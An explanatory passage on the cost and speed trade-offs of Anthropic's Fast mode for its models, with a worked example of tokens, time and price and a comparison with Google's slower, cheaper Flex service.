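Anthropic says that Fast mode leaves the model's quality unchanged. It gives no test results, but the claim is plausible because the model is the same. Anthropic's *Fast mode* page for developers who build on its models says that the mode mainly makes the model write faster, rather than shortening the delay before the first token. Fast mode also can't make a programmer's tests run faster.

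Suppose Opus 5.5 writes 20,000 tokens for a task at 50 tokens a second. At standard speed, this takes 400 seconds and the output costs 40 cents. At 2.5 times the speed, it takes 160 seconds and the output costs 80 cents. The user saves four minutes without reducing the model's reasoning, but pays 40 cents more for the output and a higher price for the input.

A faster answer is therefore likely to be less accurate when the speed comes from cutting useful reasoning, as with the lower default in March, but not when it comes from faster serving. Waiting longer doesn't guarantee accuracy. Google sells a slower service called Flex at half the standard price, with a target wait of one to 15 minutes, but the extra time is spent waiting for spare capacity rather than on more reasoning.

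In March Anthropic was already selling Fast mode for Opus 4.6, which could have cut a five-minute wait at high effort to about two minutes. But Fast mode cost six times as much, so Anthropic could hardly have made it the default for subscribers who pay a fixed fee. Subscribers still pay for it separately from their normal allowance.

Customers with a fixed budget still have to choose between faster serving and more reasoning, because faster serving at double the price buys half as many tokens. For a hard programming task, they may do better with more reasoning at standard speed. For a closed-book question, where long reasoning adds little, faster serving is probably the better purchase, and a web search may be better than either.
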